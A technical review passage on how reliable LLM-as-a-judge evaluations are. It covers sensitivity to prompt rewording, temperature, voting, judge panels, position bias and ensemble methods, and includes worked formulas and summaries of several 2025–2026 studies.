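How often a judge changes its verdicts between runs is, by itself, a poor guide to whether its ranking will change. On Arena-Hard, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on only 0.13% of verdicts, but their top fives differed at least 36% of the time because two models were nearly tied for fifth place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdicts about as often as Gemini (5.2% versus 4.9%), yet its top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs.

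The choice of questions added more uncertainty than the judge's randomness. When Ayyagari resampled both the questions and the runs, six of the nine neighbouring pairs in Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking were too close to separate with 95% confidence. There were still six when he treated the judge as perfectly repeatable.

Replacing the judge changed the order much more than rerunning it did. Two runs of Gemini had an average Kendall's tau of 0.96 on Arena-Hard, where 1 means identical rankings. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a tau of only 0.42, so they ordered about 13 of the 45 pairs of models differently. A new judge, like a new wording, can favour the same models on every run. Some of the difference may also come from how heavily each judge penalises answers cut off at 2,048 tokens.

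### The Prompt Lottery study

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how rewording a judge's prompt changes both verdicts and rankings. They had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each existing judge prompt. GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL 30B then judged the same items under all five wordings. Qwen3-VL is a vision-language model, but here it judged only text. The study covered 12 datasets and 33 combinations of dataset and judging task, at a temperature of 0.00001.

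The table shows the chance-corrected agreement (Fleiss' kappa) among the five wordings. The average and range cover all five judge models.

| Judging task | Possible verdicts | Average kappa | Range | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the dialogue response interesting? | yes or no | 0.39 | 0.15–0.55 | 0.36 |
| Is it of good quality? | yes or no | 0.26 | 0.16–0.41 | 0.19 |
| Is it specific? | yes or no | 0.39 | 0.23–0.55 | 0.33 |
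| Is it understandable? | yes or no | 0.31 | 0.15–0.60 | 0.22 |
| Does the answer match the correct one? | 1 to 5 | 0.47 | 0.20–0.85 | 0.20 |
| Does the evidence support the answer? | 1 to 5 | 0.69 | 0.55–0.90 | 0.66 |
| How good is the response overall? | 1 to 10 | 0.28 | 0.20–0.42 | 0.42 |
| Does the text convey the reference's content? | 1 to 5 | 0.39 | 0.23–0.54 | 0.23 |

The overall average was 0.40. Qwen3-VL had the lowest average of the five models, 0.33, though Llama 3.3's was almost as low. No model was steady on every task. GPT-oss-120B, for example, scored 0.85 when it checked answers for correctness and 0.15 when it decided whether a response was interesting.

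Subasic and colleagues also ran each model five times on 100 samples with the same prompt. Kappa was 0.89, so ordinary variation between runs explains little of the drop to 0.40 when they reworded the prompt at a temperature near zero. With the prompt fixed, raising the temperature to 0.7, an ordinary setting, lowered kappa to 0.39, about as low as rewording did.

The study's text describes a fall from 0.89 to 0.24, but the average in the table is 0.40. The lower figure may combine different judge models as well as different wordings, or weight the datasets differently. The table's figure is safer to use for the effect of rewording one judge's prompt.

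For a human baseline, ten annotators rated 650 items using the same set of paraphrased instructions, with at least three people rating each item. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.80. Subasic and colleagues conclude that judges vary more than people do. The comparison seems generous to the judges, because the human figure includes disagreement between different people. But the baseline is uncertain, because Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, was only 0.63 for the same annotators. The researchers also describe the human figures as normalised to a range of 0 to 1. If this means they converted a scale of −1 to 1, the reported kappa of 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary kappa of 0.60.

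### Did the paraphrases ask the same question?

Human reviewers checked that the paraphrases kept the intended meaning. Three annotators then rated how closely the two prompts in each pair matched in the evaluation they required. The average rating was 76 out of 100, so some paraphrases may have changed what the judge had to evaluate. For example, "understandable" in one prompt became "clear and easy to comprehend" in its paraphrase. A dense technical explanation could meet the first criterion but not the second. Subasic and colleagues suggest in an appendix that the longer phrase may raise the judge's standard.

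They also report that prompts with more similar meanings didn't produce more consistent verdicts. The correlation between similarity and agreement was −0.11 and not statistically significant. But nearly all the prompts had similarity scores between 0.92 and 0.95, and any relationship is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

Kappa can also be low when few verdicts change. On the yes-or-no tasks, kappa was low, but the verdict under the original prompt matched the majority verdict across the five wordings in 94.7% of cases. This could happen if the judges answered "yes" to almost everything, because a lopsided mix of answers lowers kappa.

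### Low agreement with a stable order

Subasic and colleagues tested whether the wording of a judge's instructions changed the ranking of models. They had one judge score the outputs of GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus under five wordings. They used 100 samples per task and averaged the results over three sets of samples.

| Task | Average Kendall's tau | Changes of first place |
|---|---|---|
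| Overall quality, DailyDialog conversations | 1.00 | 0 of 4 |
| Dialogue quality, Topical-Chat | 0.83 | 1 of 4 |
| Overall quality, conversations with a persona | 0.80 | 2 of 4 |
| Summary quality, SummEval | 0.64 | 2 of 4 |
| Correctness, SQuAD v2 | 0.18 | 3 of 4 |

The models' order never changed on the DailyDialog conversations, although verdicts on overall quality had one of the lowest kappas in the study, 0.28. On SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, a tau of 0.18 means that two wordings ordered about 41% of model pairs differently, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. GPT-4o ranged from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth. Yet correctness on SQuAD v2 was one of only two dataset-task combinations where average agreement between wordings exceeded 0.61, a common threshold for acceptable agreement.

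Correlation with human scores hardly changed. On the three datasets with public human scores, it was 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49 with the original prompt, and 0.44, 0.49 and 0.49 with the best of the five wordings. The original is one of those five, so the best wording can't score lower than it, but Subasic and colleagues treat this as evidence that paraphrases match or beat the original.

These results can all be true because agreement, order and correlation measure different things. Suppose a new wording makes a judge lower every score by one point on a ten-point scale. Every verdict changes, so raw agreement is zero, but the order of the models and the correlation with human scores stay the same.

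The SQuAD v2 result could come from near-ties between models. Suppose four models average 4.70, 4.71, 4.72 and 4.73 on a five-point scale over 100 answers each. If a new wording lowers four of the top model's scores by one point, that model drops from first place to last, even though 396 of the 400 verdicts (99%) stay the same.

The judge's correlation with human scores can also stay steady while its individual scores change a lot, because it may make different mistakes under each wording. If two sets of scores each have a correlation of 0.45 with human scores, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from about −0.6 to 1.

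The three sets of results also come largely from different data. Topical-Chat is the only dataset in both the ranking test and the comparison with human scores, and its model ranking was fairly stable. Subasic and colleagues do not report how often the ranking changes when the wording stays the same, so chance may account for some of the instability on SQuAD v2. They conclude that which model is best depends substantially on the prompt, but on SQuAD v2 there may have been no clearly best model.

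### Even and uneven shifts

Let $S_i$ be model $i$'s average score under the first wording. Suppose a new wording changes every model's average by a common amount $c$, plus an amount $u_i$ that differs from model to model. If model $i$ was ahead of model $j$, it stays ahead as long as

$$S_i - S_j > u_j - u_i$$

The common amount $c$ cancels out when two models are compared, so their order stays the same if the gap between their scores is larger than the uneven part of the shift that favors the lower-scoring model. A very large total change in scores can therefore leave the order unchanged, and a small one can reverse the order of two models with close scores.

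Zhang's *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) offers a good test of this condition. It collected six models' text responses to 400 HarmBench requests for harmful content. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the six models, judged whether each response was harmful, at temperature 0 and with 12 versions of the instructions that all defined harm the same way.

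The versions differed in structure and framing. Half told the judge to examine the response claim by claim, and half asked for a single overall assessment. Half gave the judge an expert role, and half only stated the task. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

Changing the instructions moved the share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. Rewording alone, with structure and framing fixed, changed the rate by up to 20.1 points. The table compares two overall-assessment versions without an expert role, whose system prompts begin "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness" and "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content".

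| Model judged | "Assess" version, harmful | "Determine" version, harmful | Range over all 12 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 20.3% | 37.5% | 13.3–37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 11.8% | 23.0% | 7.9–26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.9% | 21.8% | 4.8–21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.0% | 17.5% | 3.9–17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.0% | 5.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0–4.2% |

The harmful rates for four models rose by more than ten points, but the order stayed the same. The increase was largest for DeepSeek V3, which already had the highest rate, so the shift mostly widened the gaps between models. The safest model is the same under both versions, but DeepSeek V3 would meet a requirement of a harmful rate below 25% under one version and fail it under the other.

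This is also unusually direct evidence that the wording of a system prompt can matter, though the judge evaluated text. The user messages had the same structure, but their wording may also have differed.

Over all 12 versions, the average tau was 0.89, so two versions disagreed, on average, about the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. The reversals involved models with similar rates. DeepSeek V3 always had the highest rate, at least five points above the next model. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under nine versions, a lower rate under two, and the same rate under one.

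Zhang reports a reversal figure of 83.6% for that pair. This is the share of 1,000 resamples of the 400 requests in which at least two versions put the models in opposite orders, not the chance that a typical rewording would reverse them. He also calls MiniMax M2's position as the safest model stable, but his table lists a reversal figure of 51.5% for M2 and GPT-4.1.

Most of the sensitivity came from requests involving copyrighted material. The harmful rate for these requests varied by 39.6 points between versions, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. One likely reason is that the shared definition of harm refers to specific, actionable information. That fits instructions for making a weapon much better than a passage reproduced from a novel, so the judge had to classify such passages without clear guidance. If some models reproduce more copyrighted text than others, a stricter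 reading would raise those models' harmful rates more. The study has no human labels for these responses, so it can't show which version was right.

### A multimodal check with four systems

Ye, Hu and colleagues tested rewording on multimodal tasks in *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that research a question and write a long report. Thirty of its tasks include attachments such as images, PDFs and spreadsheets. GPT models judge each report's quality, its factual accuracy and the research behind it. The judge that checks facts can look at images directly, while the quality judge uses criteria that draw on key facts extracted from the attachments.

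For the rewording test, Ye and colleagues shortened and reordered the scoring criteria, then judged four systems again on the 30 tasks. The last column shows the change between two runs with the original prompt.

| System | Original prompt | Reworded prompt | Change after rewording | Change on a repeat run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 74.5 | 74.0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 71.6 | 70.9 | −0.7 | +0.8 |
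| OpenAI Deep Research | 70.2 | 68.6 | −1.6 | −1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Research | 68.1 | 66.8 | −1.3 | −1.7 |

The order stayed the same, as the condition predicts, because neighbouring systems were at least 1.4 points apart and their shifts differed by at most 0.9 points. The changes after rewording were about as large as those on the repeat run, so the test doesn't show that this rewording had any effect beyond ordinary variation.

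A test this small could easily miss a problem. Four ranked systems have only three neighbouring pairs. If a rewording had a 20% chance of reversing each pair independently, the order would still stay the same about half the time. Ye and colleagues also tried only one new wording, with the same judge models.

A separate test on 70 text-only tasks used Gemini models as judges instead of GPT models. Scores for six systems rose by 13.2 to 16.9 points and their order again stayed the same, but OpenAI Deep Research's lead over MiroThinker-1.7 shrank from 1.2 points to 0.1.

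The multimodal rewording test left out the systems whose order was most likely to change. Among the ten systems with multimodal results, ChatGLM Agent scored 63.6 and MiniMax-M2.5 Research 63.3. The rewording shifted the scores of OpenAI Deep Research and MiroThinker-1.7 by amounts that differed by 0.9 points. The same difference in MiniMax's favour would have put it ahead of ChatGLM Agent.

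## What repeated and reworded judging can repair

The usual remedy for an inconsistent judge is to ask it several times and combine the verdicts. This removes only errors that differ from one request to the next. If every request uses the same wording, no amount of averaging will remove the effect of that wording.

| What changes between requests | What averaging reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
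| Nothing (plain repeats) | sampling noise | effects of the wording, the order and the judge model |
| Wording of the instructions | dependence on one wording | errors the judge makes under every wording |
| Order of the candidates | position bias | errors the judge makes in every order |
| Judge model | the slant of one model | errors the models share |

A judge that always ranks detail above accuracy will choose the detailed but false description of a red bicycle however its instructions are worded and whichever description comes first. Combining its verdicts won't correct the mistake and will make it look more certain.

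### Wordings and repeats in one formula

Let $\sigma_w^2$ be the variance that wording adds to a judge's score for an answer, and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance between repeats when the wording is fixed. If the judge scores the answer under $W$ wordings, $R$ times each, the variance of the average score is

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{WR}$$

With a wording variance of 0.16 and a repeat variance of 0.36, ten calls can give very different results:

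| Ten calls spent on | From wording | From repeats | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 10 repeats | 0.160 | 0.036 | 0.196 |
| 2 wordings, 5 repeats each | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.116 |
| 5 wordings, 2 repeats each | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.068 |
| 10 wordings, 1 call each | 0.016 | 0.036 | 0.052 |

Even unlimited repeats of one wording would leave a variance of 0.16. For a fixed number of calls, repeat noise is the same in every row, so adding a new wording always lowers the variance more than adding another repeat, as long as the new wording is as good as the others. Repeats are still needed to measure the repeat noise.

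For a ranking, the two variances should be those of the gap between two candidates' scores. When the ranking covers many questions, repeats help even less, because most of the sampling noise already cancels out across the questions.

Repeats can also give false reassurance. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which the scores for 20 responses were the same on both runs, giving a perfect reliability coefficient of 1.000. In the paper's simulations, three wordings were enough to recover the wording variance on average, even for a judge whose scores never varied under a fixed wording. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits the brands that language models recommend, uses a similar formula to decide whether an audit needs more repeats or more models.

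### Why a colder judge is no substitute

Lowering the judge temperature makes repeated verdicts more consistent without extra calls, but it can increase the effect of wording. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, gave Qwen3.6-27B 40 text-only comparisons under 48 wordings, in both orders, with four calls for each combination. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical requests produced different verdicts fell from 35% to 0.6%. Their measure of how much the verdicts varied between wordings also changed, rising from 0.011 to 0.054.

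A simpler calculation would not have shown the increase. With only four calls per combination, each candidate's share of verdicts differs between wordings partly by chance, and the simpler calculation counts that chance variation as an effect of the wording. It gave 0.055 at both temperatures because the chance variation fell by as much as the real effect grew.

Feng, Meng and colleagues remove chance variation by comparing only verdicts from different calls. They checked this with a control in which all the "wordings" were the same text, so the true effect was zero. With two calls per combination, the simple calculation gave an effect of 0.041 and the corrected one gave −0.005.

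### What a majority vote can gain

If each of $n$ votes is right with probability $p$, and the votes are independent, the majority of an odd number of votes is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

For $p = 0.7$, this gives 84% with five votes and 92% with eleven. But a judge can also reach 70% accuracy by being right 90% of the time on three quarters of the items and 10% of the time on the rest, or by always being right on 70% of the items and always wrong on the other 30%.

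| Votes | Right 70% of the time on every item | Mostly right on 3/4 of items, mostly wrong on 1/4 | Always right on 70% of items, always wrong on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 75% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 75% | 70% |

In the middle column, voting cannot raise accuracy above 75%. The judge usually picks the wrong answer on the hard quarter of the items, so adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those items.

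Results for a multimodal judge suggest that many errors persist across votes. *R1-Reward* (2025) reports that its judge was 85.3% accurate with five votes and 86.5% accurate with fifteen. If the votes had been independent and equally accurate on every item, accuracy would have risen to about 96% with fifteen. *MR. Judge* (2025) also found that majority voting improved a multimodal judge, run at a temperature of 0.9 so that the votes would differ.

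### How many votes one judge needs

Yagubyan had two text-only judges compare each pair of answers 50 times. To calculate how many verdicts a judge needs to give, he drew random samples of the 50 and checked how often the sample's majority matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time, the majority of three about 90%, and the majority of eleven 95%.

These averages combine questions that needed very different numbers of votes. On the 14 questions with flip rates below 10%, three votes were enough to reach 95%. The other 15 questions needed 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 votes fell short of 95%. (The abstract says difficult questions need 15 votes just after mentioning the 95% target, but 15 votes is the requirement for 90%.) A sensible policy would be to start with a few votes on every question and add more only where they split.

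The target in this calculation is the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong. Yagubyan calls verdicts that differ from it "incorrect", but he had no human labels for these pairs.

He cites these results to recommend at least ten runs at temperature 0. But the results came from runs at temperature 1, where there was much more noise to average out. At temperature 0 most repeats return the same verdict, so it would be better to use the calls to try other wordings and to run each order an equal number of times.

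### Panels of judge models

Different models make some of the same mistakes. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel provides about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth only 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

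All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. If the nine chose the same wrong label as each other on each of those 51 items, their unanimous verdicts were right only 85% of the time.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat less overlap. Ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent ones on its main data, and 3.36 and 2.89 on two other datasets. Treating ten votes on each of 100 pairs as 1,000 independent observations would therefore greatly overstate the evidence. A panel can still reduce a bias that only one member has, such as a preference for writing from its own model family.

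### Both orders, and the ties they produce

If a candidate's lead without position bias is $m$, and being placed first adds $b$ to a candidate's lead, the measured lead is $m + b$ when that candidate comes first and $m - b$ when it comes second. The average is $m$, so using both orders cancels the bias exactly. Randomising the order only turns the bias into noise, unless each order happens to come up equally often.

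The cancellation is less useful when the judge returns only a winner. If $b$ is larger than $m$, the first-placed candidate wins in both orders, so the vote is a tie even though the judge has a slight preference.

Feng, Meng and colleagues combined four votes per item, using two wordings, each with the candidates in both orders. When they lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0, the share of items with a two-two split rose from 19% to 39%. Across five datasets at temperature 0, Qwen produced 929 of these ties, and in 905 of them it had chosen whichever candidate came first all four times.

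The rule for ties affected the conclusion about temperature. The estimated effect of the lower temperature on accuracy was −1.9 percentage points when a tie counted as a miss and +8.0 points when a coin toss settled each tie. Both margins of error include zero, but the two estimates clearly differ, because a coin toss turns half of the extra ties into correct answers. Anyone who combines both orders should therefore choose the tie rule before seeing the results.

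### Shuffled lists

The same idea works for batch rankings. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, introduced permutation self-consistency, which shuffles the candidates, asks for a ranking each time and then finds the ranking closest to all the results:

$$\bar{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} d(\pi, \pi_i)$$

Here $\pi_1$ to $\pi_m$ are the judge's rankings, and the distance $d$ is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. Suppose three shuffles of the magazine answers produce the rankings C, D, B, A; C, B, A, D; and C, B, D, A. The ranking with the smallest total distance is C, B, D, A. It disagrees with each of the other two on one pair, for a total of 2. With four candidates, a program can check all 24 orders.

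Tang and colleagues tested the method on older text models, with 20 shuffles per list. On sorting ten arithmetic expressions by value, the method raised GPT-3.5's rank correlation with the true order from 0.64 to 0.75 and GPT-4's from 0.84 to 0.90. In the sorting tests where they made the comparison, the combined ranking also beat the best of the 20 individual runs.

The method improved search result rankings in 13 of 16 tests. The gains were small and mixed for RankVicuna, a model trained on shuffled lists. This supports the explanation that the method works by reducing position bias, because RankVicuna had less of it to remove.

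Five shuffles gave 67% of the improvement that 20 shuffles gave. Raising the temperature from 0 to as much as 0.75 had little effect on the combined ranking, because shuffling already produced varied rankings. The exception was one task, where raising the temperature seriously harmed the combined ranking.

The researchers prove that the combined ranking approaches the true one as the number of shuffles grows, but only if the judge orders some items correctly every time and the rest at random. A judge that ranks longer answers higher in every shuffle doesn't meet that condition.

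### Combining five wordings

Subasic and colleagues, who found that paraphrased instructions often changed text-only judges' verdicts, also tested four ways to combine the scores from five wordings:

- *Average* takes the mean score.
- *Majority* takes the most common score.
- *Plurality* takes a score only if more than half of the wordings gave it.
- *Plurality plus average* does the same but uses the mean when no score has more than half.

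The table gives the correlation with human scores on the three datasets that had them.

| Dataset | Original wording alone | Majority | Average | Plurality | Plurality plus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Subasic and colleagues conclude that plurality works best, but it gives no score to an item without a consensus. Across all the tasks with more than two possible scores, only 58.7% of items reached a consensus. The correlations are published without item counts. If plurality leaves out the items on which the wordings disagreed, its correlations come from fewer and probably easier items.

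The version that falls back on the average covers every item, so it allows a fairer comparison. It does better than plain averaging on Upheld but worse on the other two datasets. The table's most dependable result is therefore that averaging five wordings does better than the original wording alone on all three datasets, by 0.05 to 0.12.

More wordings would probably add little. If $n$ wordings each have a correlation of $r$ with human scores and $c$ with one another, and their scores vary equally, the average has a correlation with human scores of

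$$r\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}}$$

Single wordings have an $r$ of about 0.43 on Upheld. Averaging five raises $r$ to 0.54, which implies that $c$ is about 0.54. With that $c$, averaging an unlimited number of similar wordings would raise $r$ only to about 0.58.

Subasic and colleagues also did not compare five wordings with five samples from one wording at an ordinary temperature. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from repeated judging rather than from varied wording.

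In one reported comparison, combining verdicts from different wordings of the instructions gave stronger reliability than combining verdicts from different judge models. This doesn't show that the combined verdicts were more accurate, because one model's verdicts under five wordings all share that model's bias.

### A gate that saves calls

To avoid making five calls for every item, Subasic and colleagues trained a small language model, DeBERTa, to predict whether the first verdict would match the consensus. If it predicts a match, the process stops after one call. Otherwise, the judge evaluates the item under more wordings until three verdicts agree or all five wordings have been used. This process recovered 86% of the decisions that all five wordings would have produced.

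The researchers calculate that the gate needs 1.99 calls per item on average instead of five. Without the gate, stopping as soon as three wordings agree already lowers the average to 4.25. They then assume that the gate lets 69.4% of items stop after one call:

$$0.694 \times 1 + 0.306 \times 4.25 \approx 1.99$$

But the gate's 69.4% success rate applies only to items whose first verdict matches the consensus, which were 44% of items on tasks with more than two possible scores. The gate also wrongly stops about 15% of the rest. The share that stops early is therefore 0.44 × 0.694 + 0.56 × 0.15, or about 39%, and the average is about three calls per item. The gate still saves money, but less than the study claims.

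There was no consensus on 41% of items. If the 44% figure is a share of all items, the original wording matched the consensus on about three quarters of the items that had one. Subasic and colleagues write that more than half of single-prompt verdicts disagree with the consensus, but that share would include the items with no consensus.

### Weights that depend on the image

Averaging treats every wording as equally good for every image. Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, instead give some wordings more weight for some kinds of image. Their judge, GPT-4o, compares two generated images and returns a probability for each being the better one. The method has four steps:

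1. An image model called CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, and a program uses these to sort a collection of unlabelled images into groups. One group might contain landscapes and another science-fiction scenes.
2. For a small set of image pairs on which people have stated a preference, GPT-4o gives its probabilities under every wording.
3. The program gives each wording a weight in each group, based on how much probability it gave to the images that people preferred.
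4. For a new pair, the program measures how closely the images resemble each group, then averages the judge's probabilities with the corresponding weights.

In the third step, let $p(z|x_j)$ be the degree to which labelled pair $j$ belongs to group $z$, and let $p_{aj}$ be the probability that wording $a$ gave to the image people preferred. The published objective rewards high probabilities and penalises uneven weights. It is largest when

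$$w_{za} \propto \exp\left(\frac{\sum_j p(z|x_j)\,\ln p_{aj}}{\sum_j p(z|x_j)}\right)$$

This is the geometric mean of the wording's probabilities, with pairs that resemble the group counting for more.

Suppose a group has three labelled pairs. With the wording "You are a landscape artist", the model assigns the preferred images probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. With "You are a photographer", it assigns them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. The geometric means are 0.80 and 0.56, so the weights are about 0.59 and 0.41. If a new image A then gets a probability of 0.6 with the landscape artist wording and 0.4 with the photographer wording, the weighted result is 0.52. Image A wins narrowly, whereas a plain average would have produced a tie.

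The main test used HPSv2, a dataset of human preferences between images generated from the same text. The test set has 400 groups of nine images, which give 14,400 pairs. The table shows results with ten wordings and 20 labelled pairs. Calibration error is the average gap between the judge's confidence and its accuracy. A judge with no calibration error would be right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident.

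| Method | Calls per pair | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording chosen at random | 1 | 66.7% | 0.260 |
| The best wording on the labelled pairs | 1 | 81.2% | 0.127 |
| Plain average | 10 | 80.4% | 0.142 |
| Earlier Bayesian method, same weights for all images | 10 | 81.0% | 0.114 |
| Weights that depend on the image | 10 | 82.0% | 0.091 |

The large gain in accuracy comes from not relying on a wording picked at random. Choosing the best of ten wordings with 20 labelled pairs gives almost the same accuracy as the full method, with a tenth of the calls per pair. The full method has a clearer advantage in calibration, with an error 36% lower than that of a plain average. This matters if people will review the cases the judge is unsure about.

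There is weaker evidence that the image groups themselves cause the improvement. Results were almost identical with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 groups. The new formula also takes the geometric mean of the probabilities, whereas the earlier method multiplies them. In the example above, the earlier method would give weights of 0.74 and 0.26, so it concentrates weight on one wording much faster. The new formula's more even weights could explain part of the better calibration. Running it with a single group would separate the two effects.

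Slyman and colleagues write that their weights settle on one wording per group when there are many labels. That doesn't follow from the published formula, so their software may use a different formula.

Plain averaging did better on a second test, built from MJBench, which has images of people who differ in traits such as age and gender. Images with the same caption should be equally good, so an unbiased judge should be 50% confident in either one. With the same number of wordings and labelled pairs, average confidence was 66% for plain averaging, 71% for the new method and 83% for the best single wording. Some of this difference may arise just because averaging lowers confidence on every kind of pair.

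### A crossed test for one multimodal judge

A crossed test combines every wording with every order, repeat and set of candidates, so it shows which of them changes the verdicts most. The following design compares two systems, X and Y, that answer questions about images:

1. Collect 100 questions with images. Have X and Y answer each question twice at the same candidate temperature. This gives two candidate sets per question, each with one answer from X and one from Y.
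2. Have people mark the better answer in each of the 200 pairs.
3. Write five wordings of the judge's instructions with the same criteria and output format, and ask independent readers whether they request the same judgment.
4. Send every pair to the judge under all five wordings, in both orders, twice each, at the judge temperature that will be used later.
5. Record each verdict as X, Y, tie or unreadable, rather than by position.

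Two repeats per combination are the minimum for measuring repeat agreement. Extra calls are usually better spent on more questions.

| Version | Questions | Candidate sets | Wordings | Orders | Repeats | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 30 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 360 |
| Full test | 100 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4,000 |
| Full test at two candidate temperatures | 100 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 8,000 |

Testing a second judge temperature doubles the number of calls again. Judging the 200 pairs without their images, in both orders and under one wording, would take another 400 calls and show whether the judge uses the images. If those verdicts match the originals about as often as repeat runs with the images do, the images make little difference.

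The main results are four agreement rates, each based on pairs of verdicts that differ in only one respect. The numbers here are invented:

| What differs between the two verdicts | Agreement | Loss compared with repeats | Where to spend more calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94% | – | repeats |
| Wording | 88% | 6 points | more wordings |
| Order | 79% | 15 points | both orders |
| Candidate set | 70% | 24 points | more answers from each system |

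For this judge, swapping the order of the answers would help more than adding wordings of the request, and repeating one request ten times would fix almost nothing. The loss for candidate sets isn't necessarily an error, because X may have written the better answer in one set and the worse one in the other. The human labels show how often that happened.

A report of the test should also include:

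- the full text of every wording, the model version and both temperatures;
- the share of ties and unreadable verdicts, and the rule for handling them;
- X's share of wins under each wording and in each order, which shows whether the ranking of the two systems ever reverses;
- agreement with the human labels, for single verdicts and for combined ones;
- margins of error from resampling whole questions, because the 40 verdicts on one question aren't independent.

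The results can then guide the choice of a routine that uses fewer calls. Four calls per item can cover either two wordings, each in both orders, or four wordings, two in each order. Feng, Meng and colleagues show that four wordings give the smaller squared error when the overall effect of wording is larger than its effect on position bias. In ten text-only settings, the layout they chose from earlier data came within 1.8 percentage points of the accuracy of either fixed layout, so the choice mattered little.

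The choice between one call and a four-call vote mattered more. On 120 new items, the option that earlier measurements favoured beat the other by an average of 5.9 points across five settings. Voting wasn't always the better option, because a tied vote may produce no answer.

The same team also applied two published methods for combining verdicts and checked whether extra calls removed the remaining disagreement between wordings. Doubling the calls reduced that disagreement from 18.3% to 11.0% with PGED, which removes contradictions from a set of pair comparisons. The disagreement barely changed with TrustJudge, which averages the judge's probabilities over both orders of each pair, because most of it came from the wordings themselves.
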